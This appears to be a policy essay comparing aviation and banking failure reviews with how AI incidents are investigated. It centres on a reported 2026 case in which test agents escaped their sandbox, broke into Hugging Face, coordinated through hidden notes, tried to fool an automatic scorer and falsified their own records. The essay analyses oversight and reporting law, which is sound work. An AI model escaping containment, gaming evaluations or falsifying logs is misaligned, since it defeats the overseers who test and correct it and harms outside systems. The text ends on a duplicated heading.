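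| Fiscal year | Staff (full-time equivalents) | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 111 | $70.5 million |
| 2024 | 162 | $119.1 million |
| 2025 | 189 | $100.5 million |
| 2026 (estimate) | 72 | $85.5 million |
| 2027 (estimate) | 72 | $62.0 million |

The 2025 staff figure is probably high because employees who agreed to resign stayed on the payroll for months. Nearly all the expected fall in spending from 2026 to 2027 comes from the end of one-time costs such as severance pay. Even so, expected spending in 2027 is about half of what the office spent in 2024.

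The Treasury says it is streamlining the office and will keep the data center and the research center, as the law requires. It plans to run the data center with 10 people, down from 29. The office has also shut down a shared system it had built for the council's member agencies to analyze data together.

More than 50 former officials and academics, including former heads of the U.S. Federal Reserve, wrote in support of the office in June 2025. American Banker's *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system*, by one of the signers, stresses that the office's mission is analytical, not regulatory. In January 2026 Representative Bill Foster introduced a bill to set minimum staffing and budgets for the office and the council, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. Such a law would give the office a protection that the CSB lacks.

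### The review of Silicon Valley Bank

The nearest thing American banking has to an NTSB report is the material loss review. If a bank's failure is likely to cost the federal Deposit Insurance Fund more than $50 million, the inspector general of the agency that supervised the bank must find out why, review the agency's supervision and recommend improvements where appropriate. The agency cannot waive the review, even if the failure is embarrassing.

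Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. Its assets grew from just over $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, and it put much of the new money into long-term Treasury bonds and mortgage securities. These lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities and planned to raise $2 billion in capital. The next day, customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, roughly a quarter of all deposits. On March 10 they asked for another $100 billion, and California's banking regulator closed the bank. The estimated loss to the federal deposit insurance fund, $16.1 billion, was more than 300 times the threshold for a review.

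The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) appeared six and a half months later. Like a good accident report, it identified several causes. The bank had grown too fast for its managers to control the risks, about 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, and it had removed its protection against rising interest rates as rates began to rise.

The inspector general also criticized the Fed. In June 2022 the Fed's own surveillance staff warned that banks holding such securities might have to sell them at large losses, and identified SVB as having some of the highest unrealized losses. Examiners scheduled a review of the bank's interest-rate risk for May 2023, but the bank failed in March. When it failed, the Fed still rated the bank's liquidity, its ability to pay out cash, as satisfactory. The Fed had the warning nine months before the failure,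 which counts against Lo's assumption that better information about Lehman would have saved so much money.

But the review relied mostly on the files of SVB's supervisors. The office interviewed 25 people, all current or former officials and staff of the Fed's Board or its San Francisco branch. It did not interview SVB's executives, directors or customers, so it could establish what examiners had written about the bank's management, but not how the managers themselves explained removing the hedges. According to a footnote, the review "does not serve any investigatory purposes".

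All seven recommendations went to the Fed's supervision division, which agreed with them. The review listed a 2018 law and the Fed's looser 2019 rules among the reasons supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth, but it made no recommendations to Congress or other regulators. The NTSB, by contrast, can send recommendations to whoever is best placed to fix a problem.

The Fed's staff had already written their own report in less than seven weeks. The Federal Reserve (2023) acknowledged that more work could lead to different conclusions and released supervisory documents that it normally keeps confidential. Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor, wanted an outside review. In October 2023 she said that the internal ones "have not reached entirely consistent conclusions", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed’s Bowman seeks third-party review of bank failure response* (2023). She later became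 vice chair for supervision, and the Fed hired the consulting firm Starling Trust Sciences to do the review. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* states that its aim is not to assign blame.

Lawmakers questioned the firm's independence. In a February letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they wrote that earlier reviews had already blamed deregulation that Bowman had voted for, and that the new one might shift the blame elsewhere. A June letter, also from the committee, alleged that Starling had close ties to Randal Quarles, President Trump's first vice chair for supervision at the Fed and the architect of the 2019 rules. These accusations come from opponents of the deregulation, but the arrangement gives grounds for concern because an official who supported a disputed policy hired the firm that will judge its effects.

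Starling also depends on people agreeing to talk. American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* reports that several of SVB's independent directors had spoken to the firm but several former Fed employees had refused. The NTSB could have subpoenaed those employees. Another letter published by the Senate Banking Committee says that Starling had reportedly asked for two extensions by July 2026, and suggests that a further review, after at least three others, might waste public money.

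### Objections to copying aviation

Airlines are rivals, but they gain little by hiding safety problems from each other, and many pool anonymized data through ASIAS. A trading strategy, by contrast, may be worth money only while competitors don't know it. Lo's *Congressional Testimony* proposes a law that would require important firms to report their holdings, debts and trading partners to regulators in confidence. Lo also wanted the new agency to work "in support of—not in competition with" the regulators. Fielding and colleagues counted on the participation of interested parties to produce definitive reports. Requiring firms to report is probably more reliable, since regulators saw no data on a $5 trillion market until the OFR started collecting it. Secrecy matters less once a firm has failed, because its strategy is no longer worth much, but its lenders and trading partners still have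 secrets to protect.

Causes are also harder to settle in finance than in aviation. On Alaska Airlines flight 1282, undamaged bolt holes showed that the bolts had been missing. People who agree on every date and sum in SVB's collapse can still disagree about whether the 2019 deregulation mattered, because that depends on what examiners would have done under stricter rules. Lo expected crises to have many causes that nobody would understand until after an investigation, and he therefore argued against writing rules in a hurry. Reporting on one bank is easier than reporting on a worldwide crisis, as the inquiry commission did. The board could publish the sequence of events separately from its analysis, as the NTSB does, so that a dispute over blame would not discredit the facts.

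A board that studied only disasters on the scale of 2008 might wait many years between cases, and its permanent teams would lose practice. Lo's plan avoided this by covering every failed institution, but investigators may learn little about the next crisis from a small bank that failed because of bad local loans. The $50 million threshold for material loss reviews could be a compromise, although it applies only to insured banks. Even with enough cases, it would be hard to tell whether the board was working. Researchers can compare airline accident rates from year to year because there are so many flights, but banking crises are rare enough that ten years without one could be luck.

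Publicity is riskier in banking than in aviation because a report about a weakness that several banks share could lead depositors to withdraw their money from all of them, whereas a report about a faulty bolt does not make other airplanes crash. Fed officials worried about publicity before SVB failed. Its chief executive sat on the board of the San Francisco Reserve Bank, and officials considered removing him after discussing a lower rating for SVB. They left him in place partly to avoid signaling to the market that his bank was in trouble.

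Lo thought silence could also cause panic. He suggested that the government's sporadic and inconsistent statements in September and October 2008 may have worsened the market's falls, and he wanted the board to brief the press as regularly as the NTSB does after a crash. Such briefings work best for a bank that has already closed. For banks still in business, a board could warn supervisors privately and leave names out of its public reports, but investors would then learn less than Lo intended.

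The last difficulty is that financial firms change their behavior in response to what investigators and regulators do. Traders can design a new product to avoid the latest rule, whereas an NTSB report on wing icing doesn't change how ice forms. Lo called securities law a "fossil record" of financiers' inventiveness. He proposed rules that would adjust automatically, so that nobody would need to predict which product would be dangerous next. If trading in a new kind of privately arranged contract grew past a set level, such as 5 percent of the dollar volume on all futures exchanges, it would have to move to an organized exchange.

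Firms that take a lesson seriously can still fail from a different risk. Silicon Valley Bank held Treasury bonds and government-agency mortgage securities, which carried little of the default risk that had ruined lenders in 2008. The bank still failed because those securities lost value when interest rates rose and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

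## Who records AI failures today

Artificial intelligence has no equivalent of the NTSB, or even of the inspectors general who must explain costly bank failures. The public record of its failures consists mainly of databases built from press articles, reports required by a few laws, and whatever companies choose to publish. In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and data. The public learned of this because Hugging Face announced an intrusion and OpenAI then admitted that its agents were responsible.

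### A database of news stories

McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, argued that companies kept repeating AI failures because they had no collective memory of them, the same complaint Kletz had made about chemical plants. McGregor introduced the AI Incident Database, which was modeled partly on the federal database of air accidents and already held more than 1,000 reports from newspapers, trade publications and academic work. Reports about the same event share a number. For example, incident 3 consisted of 18 reports on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

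The lessons in the database are easy to find. A company planning an automatic translation feature could search for "translate" and get 40 reports. One incident they cover is the arrest of a social media user after "good morning" was mistranslated as "attack them".

The database is weaker at recording why something went wrong, because nobody connected with it investigates the incidents. The Partnership on AI, which ran the project, got its money from technology companies and split its board between companies and nonprofit groups. Its members struggled to agree on standards, so the project left analysis to volunteers.

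Press reports are weak evidence of what caused an AI failure, because journalists can describe what a system did to somebody but rarely see the logs, instructions or training that would explain it. Accident investigators examined the 737 MAX crashes, so journalists could later draw on official findings. Journalists writing about a chatbot usually have no such findings. The number of articles reflects public interest as well as danger, and an event that no reporter hears about never enters a database that relies on the press. In September 2026, Reuters connected OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A database that relies on the press would have missed that incident for more than three months.

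### Laws that require reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but do not have to tell the public.

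The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), lists three kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and the model kills or injures someone.

Companies must alert the authorities sooner if people are in imminent danger. One law firm describes the duty as applying to large developers, while an analysis for the California State Assembly extends it to any frontier developer. The same analysis defines a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Another law firm, O'Melveny, says that the public can also report incidents and that large developers must regularly send the office their assessments of the risks from using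 their own models internally. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The Hugging Face intrusion was not reportable. Nobody was killed or injured, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Jonathan Snow, an official at the emergency office, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson added that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

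That limit is sensible for an ordinary theft of passwords, but when agents escape a test and break into another company without injuring anyone, the incident is the AI industry's equivalent of a near miss. An aviation law with the same limit would have required a report on the TWA crash in Virginia but not on the flight that had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the emergency office has received no reports, that could mean either that no model has hurt anyone or that companies have not reported the harm.

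Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener has an interest in defending his bill, and nobody can test his claim. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but after the intrusion the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

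New York and Illinois have also passed laws. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to an April 2026 article on Mondaq. Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Auditors usually check whether a company follows its own procedures rather than investigate why something failed. For example, the FAA's compliance checks at Boeing had not solved the paperwork problem behind the door plug accident.

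The European Union's AI Act has provisions on serious incidents and applies to foreign companies that put models on the European market. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the Act places extra duties on makers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, and a voluntary code of practice shows them how to comply. Duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide access to education, will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028.

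Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act fits agents badly because it assumes a finished product with fairly stable risks. They also doubt that governments have the technical expertise to enforce it. National authorities share enforcement with the EU's AI Office, so the records of one incident could end up in several places. It is unclear whether the Act covers the Hugging Face case, because the model that did most of the hacking was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

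### How the two companies found out

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off safeguards that normally stop them. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a flaw in software that supplied their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13 to look for anything that would help them pass the test.

The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes earlier signs of trouble that OpenAI's staff had seen. Agents began leaving notes for each other during training in May, and around May 26 an internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden use of the internet. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a test, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out a server, and investigators found that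 someone had taken control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on July 7.

The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know of the agents' message board or understand its importance. Kletz blamed forgetting on people who retire or move on, but here the warning was only about six weeks old and had not reached the people who decided whether to restart.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data were at risk. On July 19 another alarm led OpenAI's staff to files containing Hugging Face passwords and access keys, which the agents had left on an outside service. The two companies compared their evidence on July 20. Boeing and the FAA, by contrast, each held part of the evidence on the MD-11's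 engine mounts for years without putting it together.

OpenAI (2026) published its first account on July 21, less than a week after Hugging Face's announcement. An NTSB report normally takes a year or more. A company that wants to disclose a failure can do it much faster than an outside body because it already has the records.

### The investigators OpenAI invited

METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, responded by calling on companies to log such incidents and thoroughly investigate the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted independent researchers to conduct the investigations or at least review them. On July 29, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, agreed with OpenAI to examine how the agents had behaved.

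OpenAI and outside researchers both published accounts of the Hugging Face attack on August 26. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the researchers' was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

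The outside researchers also corrected OpenAI's July account, which said that the models wanted the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Faults in the test had given many agents impossible tasks. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their records and disqualify them. Some therefore practiced falsifying those records, and the researchers found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated.

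The researchers worked under very different conditions from the NTSB's investigators.

| | Alaska Airlines door plug, 2024 | Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the outside investigation | Congress requires one | OpenAI invited the researchers |
| Questions | The NTSB chose them | The two sides agreed on seven, one of them at OpenAI's request |
| Time | Nearly 18 months from accident to final vote | Six days on OpenAI's premises, spread over less than three weeks |
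| Control of evidence | The NTSB could subpoena witnesses, and it cut off Boeing's access | OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report |
| The company's own decisions | Central to the probable cause | Outside the agreed questions |
| Recommendations | 19 new ones, which the NTSB tracks | Not among the agreed questions |

OpenAI was more cooperative than these terms required. It first shared about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the researchers pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and gave them a wider set, for a total of about 1,300 transcripts. The three researchers took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They reported that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

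### What nobody outside could check

OpenAI limited the review to June 26 through July 13. That left out the notes from May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until July 19. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, OpenAI's handling of its own investigation and its planned remedies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had not dealt with "OpenAI's organizational failures".

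The researchers could not query the prototype that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI had locked it away. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each set of data. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking that report was not part of their work. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to confirm its main findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers, so its notes may never become public.

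The volume of evidence was a different problem, because three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long or close to it, in six days. They delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. They found that it often accepted the agents' own view of what they were doing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The NTSB's laboratory did not have this weakness because it inspected Boeing's bolt holes itself. But even official investigators may often face it with AI agents, where the evidence can be too long for people to read unaided.

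Wijk and colleagues also disclosed that they worried a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. This influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. The NTSB does not depend on an airline's goodwill to investigate its next crash. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum that carried *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted "NTSB-level access" for a neutral investigator.

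### A lawsuit as an investigation

State prosecutors can demand evidence that METR could only request. By early August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to keep everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena in September and sued OpenAI on November 16. His office says the company has not answered detailed questions about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

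California's lawsuit against OpenAI has already added to the public record. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had made public. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are OpenAI's own reports, not confirmed attacks.

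The state's complaint includes an allegation that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face intrusion. Under SB 53, incident reports go to a California office, so even a reportable case would not automatically reach a foreign government. Aviation regulators have a channel for warning each other about faulty designs, but Australia has no equivalent for AI and would have to rely on the company or the press to learn of such an incident.

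A lawsuit is a poor substitute for an accident investigation. California Attorney General Bonta has to prove that OpenAI broke consumer protection law and created a public nuisance, and he has little reason to pursue causes that would not help the case. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites OpenAI's claim that it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, and treats this as a sign of alarming gaps in monitoring. OpenAI's technical report gives more weight to the company's own alarm on July 19. A trial might establish exactly how OpenAI found out, but the two sides could also settle and leave the question open.

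The suit may also make companies less willing to publish. The state's allegations draw partly on OpenAI's disclosures, and OpenAI complains that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. Congress barred the use of NTSB reports in damages suits to avoid this effect. AI companies have no such protection for what they publish voluntarily, and SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish anything about Hugging Face. A competitor with a similar incident could reasonably decide that it is safer not to disclose it.

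### Evidence without a follow-up

OpenAI isn't the only company with such incidents. The Decoder reports that Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their systems broke into places they should not have, and that METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major developers. But no one outside these companies has a duty to collect all of these cases and look for common causes. Airlines do pool their close calls through ASIAS, though it has gaps.

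OpenAI has promised changes to containment, monitoring, incident response, and how it trains its models to behave as intended. No outside body tracks and judges these promises as the NTSB does with its recommendations. The White House agreement that the major AI companies signed in September is not binding, and METR has no right to return and check. Bonta has asked the court to order OpenAI to stop the conduct he describes, but the court would issue that order only if he wins or the company settles.

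OpenAI still holds almost all of the evidence. On July 6 it replaced the server that carried the agents' earlier notes, which wiped the old messages from the working system, though OpenAI says it kept the old server's storage. The outside researchers saw only one transcript from before that date. The attorneys general can hold OpenAI to their request while their inquiries last, but the request covers records of the Hugging Face intrusion, not transcripts of tests in which nobody has yet noticed a problem.

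## What an AI investigation body would need

In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill to create a federal board that would investigate attacks by AI agents. A Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a similar board in November. Neither bill had become law by early December. The older boards for transport, chemicals, health care and cybersecurity suggest what such a body would need, and the public descriptions of both bills leave some of it out.

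### A duty to notify

People notice when an airliner crashes, but an AI agent can break into a computer on another continent without anyone there knowing whose agent it was. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in June, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the government's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company did not notify him until September 10, when it emailed its findings to a general government inbox.

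A notification law should therefore set a deadline and name an office to contact. It should also depend on what the model did and not, like California's, on the harm that followed. Airlines have to report certain listed events whether or not they think the event was dangerous. A similar list for AI might include:

- an agent entering a system that its developer had not authorized it to use
- a model disabling or deceiving the software that monitors it
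- the theft of a model's weights
- an unexplained takeover of a server used for testing

The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Mark Warner of Virginia, instead defines an AI safety incident generally, as an event that "materially increases" the risk of danger to life, health, property or the environment. That covers near misses, but a company could argue for weeks over whether an increase in risk was material. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, would have 180 days to publish nonbinding examples.

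### Evidence and investigators

Boeing kept its factory security video for only 30 days, and OpenAI replaced the server that carried its agents' early notes before anyone outside the company knew about the notes. A board would need the power to subpoena records, and companies would need to be legally required to preserve them as soon as they reported an incident. Developers would also have to keep records of ordinary tests for a minimum period, because they cannot report a problem they have not noticed yet.

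Transcripts and system logs show what the agents did. Training records may show whether the developer had accidentally rewarded the behavior. To repeat the event, investigators would also need the exact version of the model, with the instructions and tools it had at the time.

A model can act differently each time it gets the same task, so repeating a test once would prove little. Investigators would have to run the test many times, change one condition, run it many times again and compare the results. In the Hugging Face case, faults in the test had given many agents impossible tasks. Suppose agents attacked another company in 40 of 200 runs with those faults and in 4 of 200 runs without them. That would be good evidence that the faults contributed to the attack but were not the only cause. The outside researchers could not do this with the prototype, which OpenAI had locked away.

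Companies may resist handing over this evidence. In January 2024 Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told senators that investigators needed subpoenas for large incidents in which a company had profits to protect. The Washington Times (2024) reports that another witness disagreed. The OpenAI case supports Herr, since the researchers saw only what the company agreed to show them.

The board would also need its own technical staff. The Cyber Safety Review Board relied on part-time members who kept their other jobs, while the NTSB's members work full-time. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) suggested mixing the two, to make the board independent while keeping current knowledge of industry, and wanted a public process for handling conflicts of interest. Part-time members would be a bigger problem in AI, where a member's employer could easily be the company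 under investigation or a competitor. Engineers from the developer could still help, as Boeing's did, if the board's staff led the work and did the analysis.

Staff would need a way to examine evidence that is too long for people to read in full. They could search the transcripts with a model from a different developer, so that a company's model is not used to judge that company's agents, and then have people check a random sample of its answers. The model could still miss something.

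### Witnesses

Markey's bill and the House bill would both stop the board from assigning fault or liability. That is less protection than English law gives people who talk to the health investigator. Even if an AI board didn't assign fault, a prosecutor might still obtain an engineer's statement and draw conclusions from it. The law would have to protect the statement itself. It should not protect the logs and emails behind the statement, because companies could then hide evidence by giving it to the board.

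Employees also need protection from their employers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been with a House committee since May 2025, and according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the committee has not held a markup, the session at which members amend and vote on a bill.

Another bill would give witnesses more reason to stay quiet. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes the AI Agent Accountability Act, which could make developers criminally and civilly liable if they had reason to know an agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions. Senator Chris Murphy said the heads of AI companies could go to prison. The threat might make companies more careful, but an engineer who had dismissed an alarm would probably talk to a lawyer before explaining why to investigators. Congress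 could pass both laws, as long as prosecutors had to gather their own evidence.

### Reports and recommendations

The NTSB could fully describe the missing bolts on the Alaska Airlines door plug without helping anyone cause another accident, but a full description of how AI agents escaped a test might give attackers a method that still works. An AI board would need to publish the causes and keep a restricted annex for details such as working attack code, unrepaired software flaws and anything that would help someone make a weapon. Security staff at other developers should be able to read the annex, because their companies may be using the same software.

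The board should decide what goes into the annex. OpenAI kept that power in its agreement with the outside researchers. Under Warner's bill, NIST would have to consult a developer before publishing information about a safety incident but would not need the developer's consent.

An AI board should number its recommendations and publish the replies, as the NTSB does. But federal law requires only the Secretary of Transportation to reply to the NTSB, while most recommendations about AI would go to private companies. Congress would have to require those companies to reply by a deadline too. The board would also need access to their systems to check that they had made the changes they promised.

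If a company refuses to follow the board's recommendations, only a regulator can make it act. No federal agency can set safety rules for the most capable AI models as the FAA can for airlines. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that President Trump's June 2 executive order invited developers to give the government early access to new models and stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. The board should not become the regulator, since it might then have to investigate its own rules.

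### Near misses, money and terms

ExecutiveGov reports that Markey's bill would create a voluntary, anonymized system for organizations and individuals to report cybersecurity near misses. An amendment to another bill, the House Science Committee's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, would have NIST support voluntary reporting of flaws in AI systems. A reporting system for AI would need an incentive like the FAA's waiver of penalties for pilots who file reports. The board would also need to be able to search the reports, which the NTSB cannot do with the data that airlines pool.

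Congress should also create the board by statute and set its members' terms, since the Cyber Safety Review Board had no statute to protect it. But the chemical board did not get its money on time despite having a statute, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* fixed terms may no longer prevent a president from removing members. Letting senior staff open investigations and publish reports when seats are empty would be a more reliable safeguard. Congress could also fund the board for several years at a time, so that it would not have to defend its existence every year.

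### What the bills would create

Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in the House on November 18. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the bill would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* adds that the board would need a majority vote to open an investigation and would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases.

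The FRONTIER Act would regulate AI developers instead of creating an investigation body. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it would require companies training the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept reviews by independent organizations. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and has since been redrafting it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that her version would expand incident reporting and that Obernolte had not yet agreed to it.

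The table relies on descriptions from sponsors and the press, except for Warner's bill, where it follows the bill's text. "None announced" means the public descriptions do not include the feature, though the bill might.

| Requirement | Markey's board | ROOT CAUSE Act | Warner's bill | FRONTIER Act, with planned changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify | None announced | None announced | Voluntary reports | Developers must report safety incidents |
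| Power over evidence | Subpoenas | Rules on access to information, but no subpoenas announced | No subpoenas in the incident database section | Independent reviews of developers |
| Independent technical staff | Engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts | None announced | NIST staff, and an advisory board that includes developers' experts | Independent reviewers |
| Witness protection | No findings of fault or liability | No findings of liability | Keeps submitted information from public disclosure | None announced |
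| Public report and restricted annex | Public reports, no annex announced | Recommendations, and rules to protect sensitive material | Public database that hides the names of those affected | Developers publish information about their models |
| Recommendations with a duty to reply | Recommendations only | Recommendations only | Non-binding guidance | None announced |
| Regulator that can bind developers | No | No | Fines for releasing a model without first giving the National Security Agency access | Legal duties on developers, but no link to an investigator |
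| Near misses | Investigations and voluntary reports | None announced | Voluntary reports | Broader incident reporting, details not settled |
| Terms and money | Five-year terms, no more than three of five members from one party, and no funding announced | Oversight by Congress, no funding announced | Terms of up to three years, renewable once, on the advisory board | No board |
| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced in September | Introduced in November | Introduced | Introduced in July, new text not yet published |

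The board in Markey's bill comes closest to an accident investigator. The FRONTIER Act has the compulsory reporting that his bill seems to lack, so the two would work better together. Neither would connect a board's recommendations to a regulator's rules. The SAFE AI Act outline would require companies to publish and enforce safety plans and would fine them for violations, but it does not include an investigation board, as its sponsors have described it so far.

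All these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. That is not enough to end debate in the Senate, which usually takes 60 votes, or to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain because the parties will share power. Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, so Congress may find it easier to create a board that cannot make rules than a regulator.

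Some House members have already formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents through its members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence. This could inform Congress quickly, but contacts at an AI company would have the same reasons as the company to leave things out.

### The Hugging Face case with a board

Suppose a board with all these powers had existed in the summer of 2026. The timetable below starts on July 20, when OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence and established whose agents were responsible. The board's dates are invented but follow NTSB practice, such as asking for replies to urgent recommendations within 30 days.

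| Day | What would happen | Law that provides for it now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (July 20) | OpenAI notifies the board | None, because California's law did not cover the incident |
| 2 | The board orders OpenAI to keep the transcripts, alarms, staff messages, old server and prototype model | No investigator can order this, though state attorneys general made a similar demand by early August |
| 5 | Investigators arrive, and engineers from both companies join them under the board's rules | None. OpenAI agreed terms with outside researchers on day 10 |
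| 10–40 | Investigators interview staff under legal protection and repeat the test | None |
| 45 (September 2) | The board issues an urgent recommendation to all frontier developers | Anyone can give advice, but no law sets up a body to track it |
| 75 (October 2) | Developers' replies are due | None |
| 365 (July 2027) | The board publishes its report and keeps dangerous details in the annex | None |
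| Afterward | A regulator makes the recommendation binding on developers that refused | No federal law |
| When each developer proves it has made the change | The board closes the recommendation for that developer | None |

California's lawsuit and the European Union's rules could still produce some of the information, but neither would lead to a tracked recommendation.

The urgent recommendation might address OpenAI's decision to restart testing on July 7, three days after the takeover of its server. The board could ask developers to have their software block a restart after such an event until the head of incident response has reviewed all the earlier warnings.

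A written procedure alone would be weaker than software that blocks restarts after an alert, because staff can skip a procedure, as Boeing's did with the door plug. A developer might prefer to cut off any agent that contacted an unauthorized address, and the board could accept that if the developer showed it worked. The board would not close the recommendation on the strength of a letter promising a better process. Investigators would check a sample of past alerts to see whether the software had blocked each restart, and they might also simulate an escape without warning the staff.

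An earlier report could have been even more useful. If the law had required developers to report an unexplained takeover of a test server, the board would have heard from OpenAI about a week before the break-in and might have asked about the notes agents had been leaving since May. But OpenAI may not have known on July 4 that its agents were responsible, and a board without a regulator's powers could not have stopped the tests.

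Most current bills would have handled the case less well. Markey's board would cover attacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, and someone would have had to decide whether a site that hosts AI models qualified. The ROOT CAUSE Act's board would have needed to vote to investigate. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI admitted its role, would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and would let the department order a shutdown. But it excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", which is how this incident began. It also covers only systems that companies offer to others, and OpenAI had never released the prototype.

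### Objections to copying aviation

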